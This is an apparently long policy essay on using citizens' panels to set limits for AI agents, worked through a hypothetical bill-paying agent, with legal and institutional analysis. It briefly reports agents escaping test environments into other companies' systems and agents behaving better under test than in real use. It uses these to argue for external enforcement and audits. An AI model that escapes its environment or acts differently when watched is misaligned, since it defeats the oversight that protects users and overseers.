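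Panels can also set rules for emergencies in advance, although they can't be assembled in time to respond to one. If agents were found making fraudulent payments on a Saturday, switching off every agent would stop the fraud, but it would also stop rent and heating payments due on Monday. A panel could have decided beforehand that the regulator may block payments to new recipients for up to three days, must let rent and heating payments through, and must publish its reasons within a week. Members can't foresee every emergency, so officials would also need permission to exceed these limits and a duty to answer for it if they did.

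Panels are also suited to judging conduct afterwards, but people who know an outcome tend to think it was obvious beforehand. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed this in 1995 by asking people about an imaginary city that could have paid for a precaution against flooding. Only 24 per cent of those deciding beforehand thought the city should pay, but 57 per cent of those who knew the flood had happened thought it was negligent not to have paid. Organisers could give some of a panel's small groups only the information the regulator had on the Friday night, and see whether they judge the regulator less harshly than the groups that know about the losses.

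### Why tolerable loss isn't only a question of values

Panel members cannot sensibly say how much loss is tolerable until they know what they would have to give up for each level of protection. Asked in the abstract, most people would probably want agents never to pay a fake invoice, but an agent can guarantee that only by paying no invoices at all.

Suppose 10,000 households would together lose 29,000 euros a year if their agents never asked before paying. Of this, 4,000 euros would come from payments of up to 100 euros, 10,000 from payments between 100 and 500 euros, and 15,000 from larger ones. Suppose also that people check less carefully the more often an agent asks.

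| The agent asks before | Requests per household per year | Share of bad payments people catch when asked | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 0 | – | €29,000 |
| Payments over 500 euros | 2 | 80% | €17,000 |
| Payments over 100 euros | 12 | 50% | €16,500 |
| Every payment | 60 | 15% | €24,650 |

On these invented figures, lowering the threshold from 500 to 100 euros saves the households 500 euros in total but adds 100,000 requests. Households lose more when the agent asks about every payment than when it asks twice a year. A panel that had not seen such a table might well choose the rule that sounded most cautious and get one of the worst results.

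The panel should decide whether a threshold is meant to keep total losses down or to protect the worst-hit household. This is a value judgement, and a fraud analyst has no special standing to make it. An analyst who chose 500 euros by counting only total losses would already have made it. The total is the same whether one household loses 1,500 euros or a hundred households lose 15 euros each, but the one household may miss its rent, while the hundred will hardly notice.

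The division between facts and values therefore works only if members and analysts consult each other repeatedly. Suppose the panel sets the trade-off between requests and losses, and people later catch 30 per cent of bad payments rather than the 50 per cent the analysts had expected. The regulator can then recalculate the threshold without reconvening everyone.

### What members need to know

Panel members need to know what the agent can access, how often it goes wrong, who bears the losses when it does and which of its actions people can undo, but not how engineers train a language model. They could learn this in a weekend, though the Snohomish County panel that debated acceptable error rates would have needed help with it.

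Panel members also need to know that an agent may not stay within its limits. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) points to numerous incidents in which groups of agents got out of test environments and into other companies' systems. A rule that the agent must ask before paying more than 100 euros therefore protects a family only as long as the agent obeys, whereas a rule that the bank must refuse any larger payment without the customer's own confirmation protects them even if the agent disobeys. Members who assume that software does as it is told will see no difference between the two rules and may choose whichever is cheaper.

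Specialists disagree about some factual questions, such as how often next year's agents will exceed their instructions. A briefing can't give a panel the answers and a vote can't settle them, but the panel can decide how cautious to be until the answers are known.

### Months for a panel, weeks for a product

Stanford's industry forum on AI agents met in November 2025, and one of the early reports of its results, *Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents* (2026), appeared about three months later, on 16 February 2026. On 18 November 2026, Google released a model that *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented as a cheaper route to frontier performance. A Chinese news report on the launch counted it as Google's fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks (Yang, 2026). At that pace, one company would release five or six models between a forum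 and its results.

The comparison is too pessimistic about panels. A new model isn't necessarily a new kind of agent, and a limit on payments needn't mention the model at all. It matters more that companies can very quickly change what their agents may do without asking. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code, its programming agent, would stop asking users to approve each action by default on most individual and team plans. An automated check would allow or block actions instead. The change began on 14 August, and in October the company said it would extend it to most Claude apps (Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)). No organiser could have recruited a panel in the week between the announcement and the change. The Collective Intelligence Project complains that choices about agents' autonomy and oversight "are being made by default".

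A panel could still have influenced the change if it had met earlier and set conditions for it. For instance, it might have decided that a company may stop asking for consent only after an outside tester has shown that the replacement catches at least as many harmful actions. A condition like that also applies to products nobody has designed yet, whereas a rule specifying a particular button for Claude Code would now be out of date.

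Organisers can't save much time by cutting the discussion. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) lists the forum as two sessions totalling two and a half hours. By its figures, the people assigned to the forum spent an average of about an hour and 40 minutes in the discussion rooms. That is already short for a question with as many parts as the table above. The rest of the time a panel takes goes on recruitment, briefing and analysis. Organisers could recruit members before they know the exact question, and publish the percentages within days and the commentary later.

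### Evidence that companies keep to themselves

Companies hold much of the evidence on what agents do wrong. They have to keep some of it confidential, at least for a while, because it describes how to defraud people or contains their bank records. But a panel on bill-paying agents needs very little of that confidential evidence. It needs the number of wrong payments, their size and who bore the loss, and a company can release those totals without exposing a customer or showing anyone how to commit fraud.

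A company can mislead a panel with accurate totals. If it reports that one payment in 10,000 goes wrong, for example, members may be reassured because they don't know that half the victims were over 75. A regulator with the power to inspect the records should therefore compile the figures and answer members' questions about them. Members could also see some evidence in a closed session, as jurors sometimes do, but outsiders then couldn't check the panel's reasoning.

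Some evidence is missing because nobody collects it, not because a company keeps it secret. Anthropic, for example, can see its customers' agents request financial trades, but it can't tell whether the trades go through because it doesn't see what the customers' systems do with the requests (Anthropic, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). A panel can usefully demand that somebody start collecting such data.

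A panel is much less suited to deciding whether an unreleased model is safe enough to sell, since the answer depends almost entirely on confidential tests. Members could decide which harms the tests must cover and who outside the company must see the results, but they couldn't responsibly certify the model.

### What people do when an agent asks

Participants in Stanford's forum wanted users to give final approval to risky actions. The best data on how users respond to such requests come from programmers using Claude Code, and these data cast doubt on approval as a reliable safeguard.

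Anthropic's autonomy study covers late 2025 and early 2026, when the agent still asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

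Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but people who found the agent unreliable may have quit long before their 750th session, leaving more trusting users in the data. Most interruptions were also not rescues. Users stepped in mainly to supply missing technical details or corrections (32 per cent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent).

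By August 2026 Anthropic had found that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests, which would be fine if those requests were harmless and users were catching the rest. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous one. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which probably made them careless, and Anthropic published the result to defend its decision to stop asking. These caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily as they explain the low overall rate, and the decline is what Feng and colleagues feared would happen to approvers.

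The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. Many of those rejections must have been about taste or wording rather than danger, but people evidently do read the plans. The equivalent for household bills would be a list at the start of each month of everything the agent intends to pay, which may get more attention than 60 separate requests over a year.

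These figures don't discredit what the forum's participants wanted. Programmers aren't typical of the public, a coding project is different from a current account, and people often fail to do things they sincerely want to do. They may want a rule for that reason, just as many people want a pension scheme that takes the money before they can spend it. But a panel that hasn't seen these figures is likely to overrate an approval button, so the briefing should include them and say that they came from a company with an interest in the answer.

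A better rule might be for agents to ask for approval only before irreversible actions. In the same study, only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models looked irreversible, so people might read the requests. However, Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering, where actions are easy to undo. The share would be far higher for an agent that sends money, unless the bank could reverse the payments.

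### The bill-paying agent, from panel to test

Suppose a regulator convenes a panel on agents that pay household bills, and gives members the loss table, the approval figures and an engineer to question. After two weekends, they set the tolerable loss at 200 euros per household per month, counting only money the household can't get back. They also decide that the agent must always get consent before paying a new recipient, before paying a known recipient whose account number has changed, and before making any payment that would leave too little for the rent. A member who regularly runs out of money before payday proposed the rent rule, which none of the analysts had thought of.

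The regulator then has to turn this into testable rules. "Too little for the rent" might become a balance below the rent and heating due in the next 14 days. For the 200 euros, it could require banks to get the customer's confirmation before making any further payment that they can't recall, or require the agent's maker to refund losses above that sum. Under the second rule, the household is out of pocket while it waits for the refund. The regulator should show its draft to some of the panel's members and ask whether it is what they meant, because sponsors in France and Ireland changed the meaning of panels' proposals when they redrafted them.

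Technical bodies could help draft the limit. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has begun an initiative on standards for AI agents and announced sector-specific listening sessions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026). The center's standards are voluntary, so someone else would have to make the limit binding.

Evaluators would test each product before sale. Suppose the rule allows an agent to skip a required request in fewer than one case in 1,000. An agent that fails at exactly that rate has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row (0.999 to the power of 3,000), so an evaluator needs roughly 3,000 faultless tests to be fairly sure that the true rate is lower. Software can run those overnight. A new model every fortnight is therefore not much of a problem at this stage, because evaluators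 can repeat the tests without reconvening the panel. They should also check a sample of real payments, since an agent may behave better in a test than in real use.

A year later, a new panel would review the losses, the refunds, how many requests people received and how many they approved within a second or two. It would judge whether the regulator and the companies had done what they promised, and whether the 200-euro limit was still right. Two panels of 40 people can easily differ by chance, so the limit shouldn't change if the new panel only narrowly prefers 250 euros. If members found that people had approved nearly every request without reading it, they would have a good reason to change which cases require consent, even if losses had fallen.

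### Letting AI run the discussion

If discussion is the short part of the process, using software to run it saves money more than time. Software does seem able to run it. In a Finnish trial that Gelauff and colleagues describe, Kimmo Grönlund and his team randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on Stanford's platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the discussions were equally good.

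The platform's limited role is part of its appeal. It manages the queue and can suggest an argument from the briefing that the group has neglected. It offers no opinion and doesn't correct false statements, so a member who wrongly believes that banks always refund fraud can repeat this until another member or an expert objects.

Software can also write up a panel's discussions, which is riskier. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, ask whether AI could ease the conflict between broad participation, careful discussion and political equality. Their example is a system that drafts statements for a divided group to agree on. In earlier experiments, people often preferred its drafts to those of human mediators. But a statement everybody likes may leave out what they disagreed about. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled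 Deliberative Democracy*, warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views, as when 200 comments about one immigrant neighbourhood disappear among 10,000 about a transport plan. He also points out that no established international standard exists for such tools. On a panel about agents, a summary would drop the sort of point the blind shopper raised, so members should check the text against their own notes before voting.

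### Sending an agent to deliberate

HABERMOLT, a public website, goes further and lets AI agents deliberate while their users are absent. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and joins discussions on its own initiative. The agents write opinions, then propose and rank joint statements. Users get a weekly email and can correct what an agent wrote in their name. This process would certainly be fast. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions with only 159 agents (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*).

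The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes scored 0.745 on average, and those written after an interview on the specific topic scored 0.649, though this comparison is rough because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase. Longer notes on the user didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The most likely explanation is that the language model filled in its own view where the notes didn't cover the topic. If that happened on a panel about AI agents, a good part of what was presented as public opinion would come from a model built by a company that sells agents.

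Anthis and colleagues tested the idea more carefully by having 746 Americans, recruited online, help set a budget for AI safety in three ways. Each person joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people, sent an agent to speak for them, and gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Participants were most satisfied with joining the discussion themselves, which they rated 7.6 out of 10 on average, though sending an agent came fairly close at 6.9. The single AI averaged 6.1. When asked to compare talking with other humans to sending an agent, participants were evenly divided, but none of them had talked with other humans in the study.

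Anthis and colleagues also ran discussions with simulated people. In 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of agents, the simulated public reached agreement at the earliest possible round every time, unlike human panels. When the researchers switched to dividing a fixed budget, so that somebody had to lose, the outcome moved towards whoever had told their agent to write more or cooperate less. People who knew this would have an advantage over those who told their agents to listen.

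Anthis and colleagues suggest that such agents could handle confidential evidence that companies and governments can't show to the public. This is an ingenious proposal, since software can read a file and retain nothing from it. But the person represented would learn only the conclusion, so she couldn't tell whether the evidence would have changed her mind or whether her agent had argued as she would have. That is close to the blind deference Lafont objects to.

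Simulation is better used to prepare a human panel. *Agora* (2026) describes a system that uses real interviews to predict how people would react to a policy proposal and why. Organisers could try twenty draft questions on it, drop those everyone seems to agree on, and spend the members' time on the rest. If the predictions are wrong, the organisers lose a little time, but the members still make the decisions.

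### An assistant that argues too well

The strongest reason for caution about using AI in a panel's deliberations comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In nearly 19,000 text conversations, AI systems and people tried to change others' minds on British policy questions or, in one study, to raise money for charity. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, and AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than these debaters did. Among people who began on the opposing side, 48 per cent changed sides after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. If those rates held on a panel with 20 opponents of a spending limit, about ten would switch to supporting it after talking to a one-sided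 chatbot, and five to seven after talking to a one-sided human.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people largely couldn't tell them apart. Wordier agents also had more influence in experiments by Anthis and colleagues, so the problem may be much the same when the audience is software.

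A panel's assistant isn't supposed to argue for anything. A chatbot that answers members' questions, like the one in the wearables forum, has more opportunity to do so than an assistant that only manages the queue. Organisers can keep the chatbot's answers short, save every exchange for outsiders to inspect, and refuse to let a company that sells agents supply it. They can't control what members do between weekend sessions, when some will ask the chatbots on their phones, which may come from companies that sell agents.

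Delaying the final vote offers a panel some protection from an AI's influence. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A panel that votes on the afternoon of its last session votes when any such influence is near its strongest. The researchers didn't measure how quickly the effect faded, so nobody knows whether waiting a month would be enough. But a second vote by post some weeks later would cost very little, and a regulator could hold off on the rule if a majority no longer supported it.

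## Proposed bodies and the powers they would need

The regulator in the hypothetical case of the bill-paying agent had the legal power to set a limit, money to pay the panel's members and access to companies' records. The assemblies that scholars and campaigners now propose for AI would have to get all three from somebody else, usually a government or the companies.

### How much power changes hands

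*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) grades how much power an AI company or regulator gives up to a democratic process. Its "democracy levels" draw on the levels of driving automation. Two of the team, Kevin Feng and Amy Zhang, also worked on the five autonomy levels for agents. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | What the democratic process does | A spending limit for agents |
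|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company picks 500 euros |
| 1 | Informs the company, which chose the question and interprets the answer | A panel prefers about 100 euros, and the company does as it likes |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand | 100 euros applies unless the board rejects it within 30 days |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible and within the panel's remit | 100 euros applies |
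| 4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when a set condition is met | A new panel meets whenever losses pass a set figure |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes, within a system of checks and balances | Panels and other bodies decide when to review the limit and who sits |

Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's forums at level 1 and say Anthropic's experiment with public rules arguably belongs there too. The rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts reach level 4, but the board wasn't designed to represent the public, so a high level doesn't make a body democratic. The team judges quality separately and warns that giving more power to a badly run process can commit everyone to a bad decision.

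The levels are cumulative, so they don't fit a body like the permanent council in Ostbelgien, which chooses its own questions (level 5) but can't make parliament accept the answers (level 1). Control of the agenda may matter more than the scale implies, because a company could safely promise to obey every answer if it only asked about trivial matters, such as the colour of the approval button.

### A standing assembly and a council of 100

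The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) recommends that the UK government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, with lasting funding. The assembly is meant to give the people most affected by AI decisions, including children, a continuing say. According to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, the recommendation came from a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. A professor of democratic innovation designed the event, and the university wrote up the results. The recommendation is informed advice, but weak evidence that the public wants an assembly.

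The university also cites a 2025 survey in which 60 per cent of UK adults said they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. People can feel unheard without having a citizens' assembly in mind, so the survey doesn't prove much about demand for one. Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* records that a petition for a national assembly with binding recommendations closed that September with 85 signatures. Hardly anyone can have seen the petition, so it doesn't prove much either.

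In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes an American body with more power over a narrower question. A council of 100 randomly selected people would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing. It would choose three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. The federal government would then buy only models trained on one of the three. Companies could refuse, but they would lose federal contracts. Frazier expects private customers to start asking for the same standard.

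Choosing a constitution is easier than drafting one, and a purchasing rule doesn't need to regulate anybody. The weakness is that the council might have only existing constitutions to choose from. If three leading companies submitted theirs and the council picked those, nobody would have to change anything. Experts in government and industry would also compile the training materials, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, would probably vet them. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, notes that the centre has changed its name twice and is still part of the Commerce Department. Council members would depend heavily on an office whose superiors may have strong views about which constitution the council should choose.

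### Consent from people nobody asked

A household agent with access to email also reads messages from the landlord, the doctor and the children's school, none of whom agreed to this. The consent assemblies that Kyi and colleagues imagine could deal with such cases. A regulator or company would submit a request to use data for some purpose, and a neutral organiser, perhaps the national data protection authority, would assemble a representative group. Its members could accept the use, attach conditions or reject it. Companies could give evidence but wouldn't run the assembly. A regulator or company that didn't follow the group's decision would have to explain why.

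Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations with at least 75 per cent support. A panel that split 60 to 40 against letting agents read other people's emails would recommend nothing, and the agents would keep reading them unless the law made refusal the default. A rejected company could also take a revised request to a new panel. If each panel had a one in five chance of approving the request, a company that asked five times would have a 67 per cent chance of at least one approval. Requiring companies to change the request substantially and wait a year would make repeated requests much less attractive.

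The proposal would also let individuals opt out of the collective decision. That would be simple for someone browsing a website, but a landlord can't easily opt out of dealing with a tenant's AI agent.

### Assemblies for the whole world

Landemore's plan of August 2026 starts with the AI companies, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month. It has three tiers:

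1. The companies' models ask people everywhere what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, the models draft an interim constitution for AI, showing where regions disagree.
2. People discuss the questions with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global citizens' assembly, which can ratify, amend or replace what came before.

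She would have preferred to begin with in-person assemblies, but now fears there may not be time. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had already made the case for random selection in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI*. She asks the companies to contribute resources and governments to provide public funding and official standing, and thinks the UN should convene the final assembly.

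The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate but also invoke. Those who refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips, though somebody would first have to make those deals conditional on taking part.

Landemore acknowledges the risks of the first tier. Chatbot users don't represent humanity, and she cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries. It found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's and that the models tended to flatten moral differences. She responds that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them. In the United States, though, women waited more than 130 years after ratification for a constitutional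 right to vote. An interim document could also be hard to replace once companies had trained their models on it.

The Citizens' Track is more modest. So far, it is a campaign to open a channel between citizens and diplomats. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the people running international AI talks to create "docking points", where they would hear and respond to the results of public deliberations. The obvious place is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. According to the campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, which convened the People's Panel on AI. In September the campaign was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

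DemocracyNext doubts that global assemblies produce anything specific enough to use. It cites a global climate assembly whose declaration included seven one-sentence statements, one of which called for everyone to affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement.

### The race as a stag hunt

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI models to improve more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, but the race continued. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, explain this with a parable from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, he gets a smaller but certain meal, and the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and goes after the hare only when he stops trusting the others to stay.

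For AI companies, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead that a company gets by racing. Suppose these are one company's payoffs:

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

The company does best by doing whatever its rival does. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so it should slow down only if *p* is above two thirds. With one rival and a *p* of 90 per cent, it slows down. With five such rivals, who decide independently and must all slow down, the chance that they all do is only 59 per cent. Racing is then worth about 2.6 and slowing down about 2.4, so the company races even though it would rather everyone slowed down.

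Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom a company brings in and who judge it against its own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. They also describe a second race, between Washington and Beijing, which gives the American companies their main argument against binding rules.

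Assurance that a rival will slow down helps only if a company values a shared slowdown more than a lead. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the company would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a lead is worth 10 if all goes well and nothing if it ends in disaster, while a shared slowdown is worth 7. The slowdown is then better only if the chance of disaster is above 30 per cent, so somebody who puts the risk at 40 per cent is in a stag hunt, while somebody who puts it at 10 per cent is in a prisoner's dilemma.

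The chief executives may think everyone would gain most by slowing down together, but the White House doesn't seem to. Austin reports that President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. Kornbluh reports that Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. A witness can reassure governments that want to slow down, but the US government doesn't sound like one of them.

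An assembly couldn't inspect a data centre itself, so it would be judging inspectors' reports. Its advantage is that no company or government would have picked its members, provided that the Chinese and US governments both let organisers hold an honest lottery.

Limits on agents can involve a similar problem. A company whose agent asks before paying may lose customers to one whose agent doesn't. Within one country, however, a regulator can require every agent to ask, so no company has to trust its competitors to do the same.

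### Where the proposals stand on the scale

| Proposal | Level | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing UK assembly | 1 | A law making its rules the default unless ministers publish reasons |
| Council of 100 | 4, but only for federal contracts | A law covering every model on sale |
| Consent assemblies | About 2 | A law making their decisions binding |
| Three-tier consultation | 1 | National laws that adopt its constitution |
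| Global assembly on AI's pace | 1, until companies or governments agree to obey it | An agreement beforehand, with inspections |
| Citizens' Track | 1 at most | A promise by governments to adopt its answers or justify refusing |

The council of 100 ranks highest because its choices would bind federal buyers and a new council would meet every two years. It is also the only proposed body whose main sanction, losing a customer, already exists.

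### What the law would allow

An assembly chosen by lottery has no legal power of its own. Either a legislature must grant it that power or, much more easily, an authority that already has the power must adopt the assembly's answers.

In the UK, Parliament could pass an act letting an assembly set spending limits for agents, and courts could check that the assembly stayed within the act. Without such an act, a minister couldn't promise to obey an assembly. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the High Court quashed the housing minister's refusal of permission for a gravel pit. He had refused it under a policy of following the agriculture minister's objections, which in effect let somebody else make a decision that Parliament had given to him. A court could quash a regulator's decision for the same reason if the regulator had promised to adopt whatever a panel said. The regulator can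 give the panel's answer a lot of weight, but it must make the decision itself.

American courts have distinguished private bodies that decide from those that advise. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set terms for the rest of the industry. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates the figures but a federal agency makes the final decision. Unlike the coal producers, a citizen panel has no competitors to harm, but it would still be safest for an agency to adopt the panel's limit as its own.

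Making the members public officials raises another difficulty. Under the US Constitution, only the President, a court or the head of a department can appoint people to continuing posts with significant federal authority, and some appointments also need Senate confirmation, so a lottery alone can't fill these posts. This might be a problem for Frazier's council, because its members would serve for two years and decide who may sell AI to the government. Congress could have a department head appoint the people chosen by lottery, or have purchasing officials formally approve the council's decisions.

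Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has stopped EU institutions from giving wide discretion to outside bodies. In 2014 it let the EU's securities regulator keep an emergency power over short selling because the legislation set precise conditions for using it. By the same logic, a panel that chose a payment threshold between 50 and 500 euros, using criteria listed in a law, would be easier to defend than one that decided how much autonomy agents should have.

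Consent assemblies might not need new legislation. Kyi and colleagues suggest recording the assemblies' decisions as codes of conduct under Article 40 of the EU's data protection law, with a body to monitor compliance under Article 41. But trade associations and similar bodies prepare those codes, and companies choose whether to sign them, so an assembly would need the industry's cooperation.

### Binding a company's directors

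A company can follow a panel without any new law, but it is harder for the company to ensure that it will keep doing so. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement, though they can still keep a promise to a panel if the promise is in a properly made company contract or in the company's articles of association. Shareholders can usually change the articles with a 75 per cent vote.

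In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, the board runs the company unless the law or the company's charter says otherwise. Since 2024, Delaware law has explicitly allowed a company to agree with a shareholder not to take certain actions without the approval of another person or body. A trust could buy a share and sign a contract with the company that requires a citizen panel's consent before the company raises its AI agents' spending limit. No court seems to have considered such an arrangement with a citizen panel, and the directors would still have to act in good faith when signing it.

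Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such corporations must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This duty helps directors justify accepting a panel's limit that reduces revenue, but it doesn't oblige them to accept one. Ovadya and colleagues add that even shareholders who care only about profit may gain if sharing power helps the company avoid harsher regulation or a loss of public trust.

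Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas go further in an article for Democracy Without Borders, proposing that a worldwide citizens' assembly replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board. Delaware allows only individual people to be directors, so an assembly couldn't hold a seat as a body. Its members could become directors, with the legal duties of the role, or the assembly could have the power to appoint and dismiss directors.

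A company can also bind itself technically, which Ovadya and colleagues treat as a separate test. The company behind the bill-paying agent could let customers' banks enforce the 100-euro limit, so that its own engineers couldn't raise it overnight.

If several companies promised one another to follow the same panel's decisions, they might break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing on the terms of their products. Austin reports that AI companies call antitrust the biggest obstacle to working together on safety. A voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September 2026 approves regular meetings to set safety standards. Austin thinks this looks like an informal waiver that the administration could withdraw from companies whose plans it dislikes. A regulator's order would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

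### Questions, money and evidence

Each of these bodies should be able to take up a question without a request from a company or minister. Under Kyi and colleagues' plan, requests come from regulators and companies, so an assembly couldn't examine a harmful practice that neither wanted to discuss. A law could let a set number of people petition for a panel, or require one whenever losses caused by agents passed a certain figure. Frazier's plan partly does this by letting outsiders petition to add a constitution to the menu, but few groups other than large campaigns could collect the 100,000 signatures required.

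Independent funding is harder to find, because AI companies have far more money than most campaigners. Landemore's global consultation would rely on companies' models and resources at the start, when the questions and the first draft take shape. The UN could check the final stage, but only after the companies' models had written the text under debate. A compulsory levy would be better. A charge of one cent a month on each of ten million household agents would raise 1.2 million euros a year, and no company could stop paying because it disliked a recommendation. The legislature should fix the levy for several years so that ministers couldn't use it to put pressure on the panel.

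The panel also needs evidence selected by someone other than the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are modelling their new standards body on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and gets its money from them. Austin objects that FINRA works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a public regulator, oversees it. A citizen panel couldn't provide that oversight, because it has no inspectors and no power to demand documents. But it could tell a regulator which figures the panel needed, if the regulator had a legal duty to obtain them.

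Someone also has to judge whether the reasons for rejecting a panel's answer are good enough. Kyi and colleagues suggest running another assembly when there is a disagreement, but by then the company would have had months without the limit. If the panel's answer applied by default, the company would not gain from the delay. If a regulator departed from that answer, a court could check that it had considered the panel's reasons.

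### The case for legislatures and regulators

A sceptic could argue that a regulator already meets these needs, with a budget, inspectors and the power to fine people. Building the same capacity around an assembly would be slow and expensive. The assembly would also have disbanded by the time a limit went wrong, whereas a court or parliamentary committee could still question a regulator's staff. Those staff could also keep the payment limit consistent with the rules on fraud, privacy and refunds, which separate panels might not.

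On this view, panels should advise and the usual institutions should decide. Some people who favour assemblies accept part of this view. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that officials act in an emergency within bounds that an assembly had set earlier. Polls also lend little support to binding assemblies. Austin cites one in which 57 per cent of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation, and another in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. These figures show support for rules, but they don't show that respondents cared whether the rule-makers were chosen by lottery.

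One Project's *How to Make AI* makes the opposite case, calling for assemblies with "real authority to set binding goals and constraints" because lobbyists have learned to capture ordinary politics. Ovadya and colleagues add that companies can act faster than governments and know more about their systems, that politicians may want to entrench their own power, and that AI crosses borders. Several of the team work for organisations that promote or run these processes, but the points are fair. These points are a better argument for experiments inside companies than for a national assembly with binding powers. A legislature that is too divided to regulate agents will probably also fail to create an assembly with the power to do so.

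*Cloud Voting*, by the economists Gersbach and Kolleck (2026), shows how the choice of who gets the final say might vary with the issue. In its mathematical model, a constitution gives the final say to parliament or to a citizen panel depending on turnout, which can reveal how much an issue matters to people. If parliament is nearly unbiased, the best rule lets parliament decide when turnout is low and citizens decide when it is high. If parliament is moderately biased, the best rule may switch back and forth between the two as turnout rises, which would be very hard to explain to the losing side. The model suggests leaving minor technical settings to parliament, or in practice to a regulator. It is less useful for a panel that pays its members to attend, because their turnout would partly reflect the payment.

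The sceptics' arrangement also works only if the regulator is willing to regulate. If an American panel advised the Commerce Department's testing centre to make agents ask permission before making payments, its advice would go to an administration that has threatened companies for slowing down. The panel should therefore also send its report to Congress and the states, since states can pass their own AI laws, as Colorado has done.
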